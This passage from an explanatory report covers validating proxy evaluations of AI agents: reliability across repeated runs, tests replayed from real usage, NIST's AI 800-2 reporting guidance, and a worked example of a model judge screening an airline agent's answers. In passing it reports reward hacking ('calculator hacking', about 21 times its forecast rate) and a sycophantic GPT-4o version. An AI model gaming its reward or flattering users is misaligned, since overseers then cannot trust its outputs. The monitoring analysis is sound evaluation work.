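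The intended use also determines which kind of success matters. Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of attempts. The first always solves the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the second has a 70% chance of solving any given task. If each task is run five times, the first agent succeeds every time on 70% of tasks and the second on only about 17%. The airline could send the tasks the first agent always fails to staff, but it couldn't tell in advance when the second would fail.

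Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study that ran 14 models five times on each task. Agents often got different results when they repeated the same task, and some failed when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Accuracy rose steadily from the early 2024 models to the late 2025 models, but reliability improved only slightly. The study used few benchmarks, and the researchers call its findings preliminary. They suggest that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to work alone.

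### Tests built from real use

Developers can make a test more representative by building it from records of real use. They take past conversations, remove the old model's last reply, have the new model write its own, and grade the result. The requests then come from real users, so they keep the vagueness that exam questions lack.

OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking, described earlier, shows that a proxy needs more than real requests to replace direct testing. The real rate was about 21 times higher than forecast, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. The forecast correctly predicted that the behaviour would occur, but it would have been a poor basis for deciding whether the rate was acceptable.

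Usage records can also show that a test is too pessimistic. Hsu and Arnesen, for example, found that models did worse in a safety test than in similar real coding sessions. But data from real users doesn't help if developers measure the wrong thing. In 2025, thumbs-up ratings made a sycophantic version of GPT-4o look good.

Replaying old conversations tests only the new model's next reply to a conversation that another model has shaped. If the old model asked for the customer's booking number early on, the test can't show whether the new one would have remembered to. The problem is worse for agents, because the records don't contain the results of actions the old agent never took, and someone has to simulate those results. Customers' requests may also change once they learn what the new agent can do.

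A record of past forecasts would make such tests much more useful. Suppose a developer forecasts the rates of 20 kinds of failure before each release and later publishes the actual rates. If the actual rate is almost always less than five times the forecast, evaluators could multiply the next forecast by five to get a cautious estimate. A single published comparison, like the one for calculator hacking, is not enough to choose that multiplier.

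### What NIST asks evaluators to report

Readers can judge these claims only if evaluators publish enough detail. NIST is developing voluntary guidance on this, called AI 800-2. It released the first draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The International Network's July guidance still cites that draft.

The draft covers the choice of objectives and benchmarks, the running of the evaluation, and the reporting of results. According to the Princeton researchers' comment, its advice on reporting includes the following:

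- Evaluators should analyse the results statistically and state the uncertainty.
- They should share details of the evaluation, and consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals.
- They should consider releasing transcripts, which the draft treats as an emerging practice.
- They should qualify their claims, so that readers don't take a benchmark score for more than it is.

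The Princeton researchers support these practices but want NIST to give reliability the same prominence as capability. They also argue that transcripts are essential for judging safety. They examined full transcripts in their study of τ-bench and found that the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

NIST has since published drafts on other kinds of evaluation. In August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own objectives. In November, NIST invited comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Uplift studies can supply evidence from real users, which automated benchmarks lack.

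### An example: screening an airline's answers

Suppose the airline's agent drafts 10,000 answers a week. The airline wants a model judge to read each one, so that staff read only the answers it flags and the rest go straight to customers.

**The sample.** The airline runs a week-long pilot in which staff still answer every customer while the agent drafts its own answers in the background. The judge flags 840 drafts and passes 9,160. Staff review all 840 flagged drafts and a random 1,200 of the others. The airline will need to repeat the pilot in a week of storms and cancellations, because a quiet week contains few of the hardest questions.

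The reference standard is set by two experienced employees, who grade each draft separately without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third who settles any disagreement. They compare every amount with the booking system. The judge needs the same booking record and the whole conversation, or it cannot detect a wrong refund.

**The acceptable detection rate.** The airline knows that about 1% of its employees' own answers are wrong, and it requires the answers it sends automatically to be no worse. If 4% of drafts are bad and the judge wrongly flags 5% of good ones, then by the earlier formula for failures among passed outputs, the judge must catch at least 77% of bad drafts (d ≥ 0.77).

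In the pilot, the staff find 360 bad drafts among the flags and 5 among the 1,200 sampled passes. At that rate, there would be about 38 bad drafts among all 9,160 passes, so the judge flagged about 360 of 398, and d is 90%. Allowing for chance, the share of bad drafts among the passes could be almost 1% and d could be as low as 80%, so the judge only just meets the standard.

That result covers ordinary mistakes. Wrong advice about flying with medical oxygen could kill someone, so the airline might want a d of at least 97% for it. The airline would need about 100 bad answers of this kind to establish that, even if the judge missed none of them. If only one occurs each week, collecting them would take about two years. Sending every question about medical oxygen to staff is more sensible. The rule that picks out those questions is itself a check, so the airline has to test it with messages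 that describe the equipment in different words.

**Continuing review.** After the launch, staff read all the flagged answers and a random 300 of the passes each week. They should find one or two bad answers in that sample. The airline could investigate whenever they find five or more, which would happen in about one week in 100 even if the share of bad answers among the passes had not risen. If that share rose to 2%, the airline would have about a 70% chance of detecting the change in the first week and about a 92% chance of detecting it within two weeks.

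**Revalidation.** Weekly review catches gradual changes, but the airline shouldn't wait for it after a change that it knows about. It should repeat the validation when:

- it or a supplier changes the agent, the judge, or the software that connects them
- the refund rules change
- the service adds a language or a new way to contact it, such as telephone calls
- developers use the judge's verdicts to train the agent
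- complaints or the share of flagged answers change sharply.

The work required depends on what has changed. If the airline replaces only the judge, it can run the new one on answers staff have already graded, which takes very little time. If it replaces the agent, it needs new answers and new grades, because the new agent may make mistakes the old one never made. If the refund rules change, even the old grades may be wrong.

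Official advice on monitoring AI systems after release is less developed. NIST held three workshops on the subject in 2025 and reviewed the literature. Its report, AI 800-4 (NIST, 2026), records repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

### Is validation worth the cost?

Validating a proxy requires some of the work it is meant to save, but it can still save time overall. In the airline's pilot, two people each read 2,040 drafts, which takes 136 hours in total at two minutes a draft. Continuing review takes another 38 hours a week. Reading all 10,000 answers would take about 333 hours a week, so the airline recovers the time spent on the pilot within the first week.

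Whether a proxy saves money depends on how often evaluators can reuse it before they have to validate it again. If each direct test costs C, each use of the proxy costs P, and validation costs V, the proxy saves money after more than V / (C − P) uses. Suppose a trial with real customers costs $20,000, the same test with simulated customers costs $500, and a study comparing the two costs $25,000. The simulation pays for itself on the second use. If every new model requires a new comparison, the simulation never pays for itself, and the company would do better to test with real customers each time.

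The objection is harder to answer when direct testing is impossible. Evaluators can't safely run a trial of a biological attack, whatever their budget, so part of the evidence will always be missing. They have to make a narrower claim, such as that a model lacks certain knowledge, and leave a wide margin for what they can't observe.

A proxy with incomplete evidence can still be useful for ranking systems, as long as its errors are similar for all of them. In the ChatBench study, the exam correctly put GPT-4o ahead of Llama, although it exaggerated the advantage people gained from using GPT-4o. A company could use such an exam to reduce ten models to two and then try those two with customers. It shouldn't use the exam to choose between models with nearly equal scores, or to decide whether a model is good enough.

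A proxy can also screen cases for people to examine. The International Network considers automated evaluation particularly valuable as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review. The amount of evidence needed for screening depends on what happens to the cases the proxy doesn't select. If the airline sends them to customers unread, it has to know the judge's detection rate. If staff already read a random sample and the judge only adds suspicious answers to it, a poor judge wastes some of their time but doesn't reduce how much they read.
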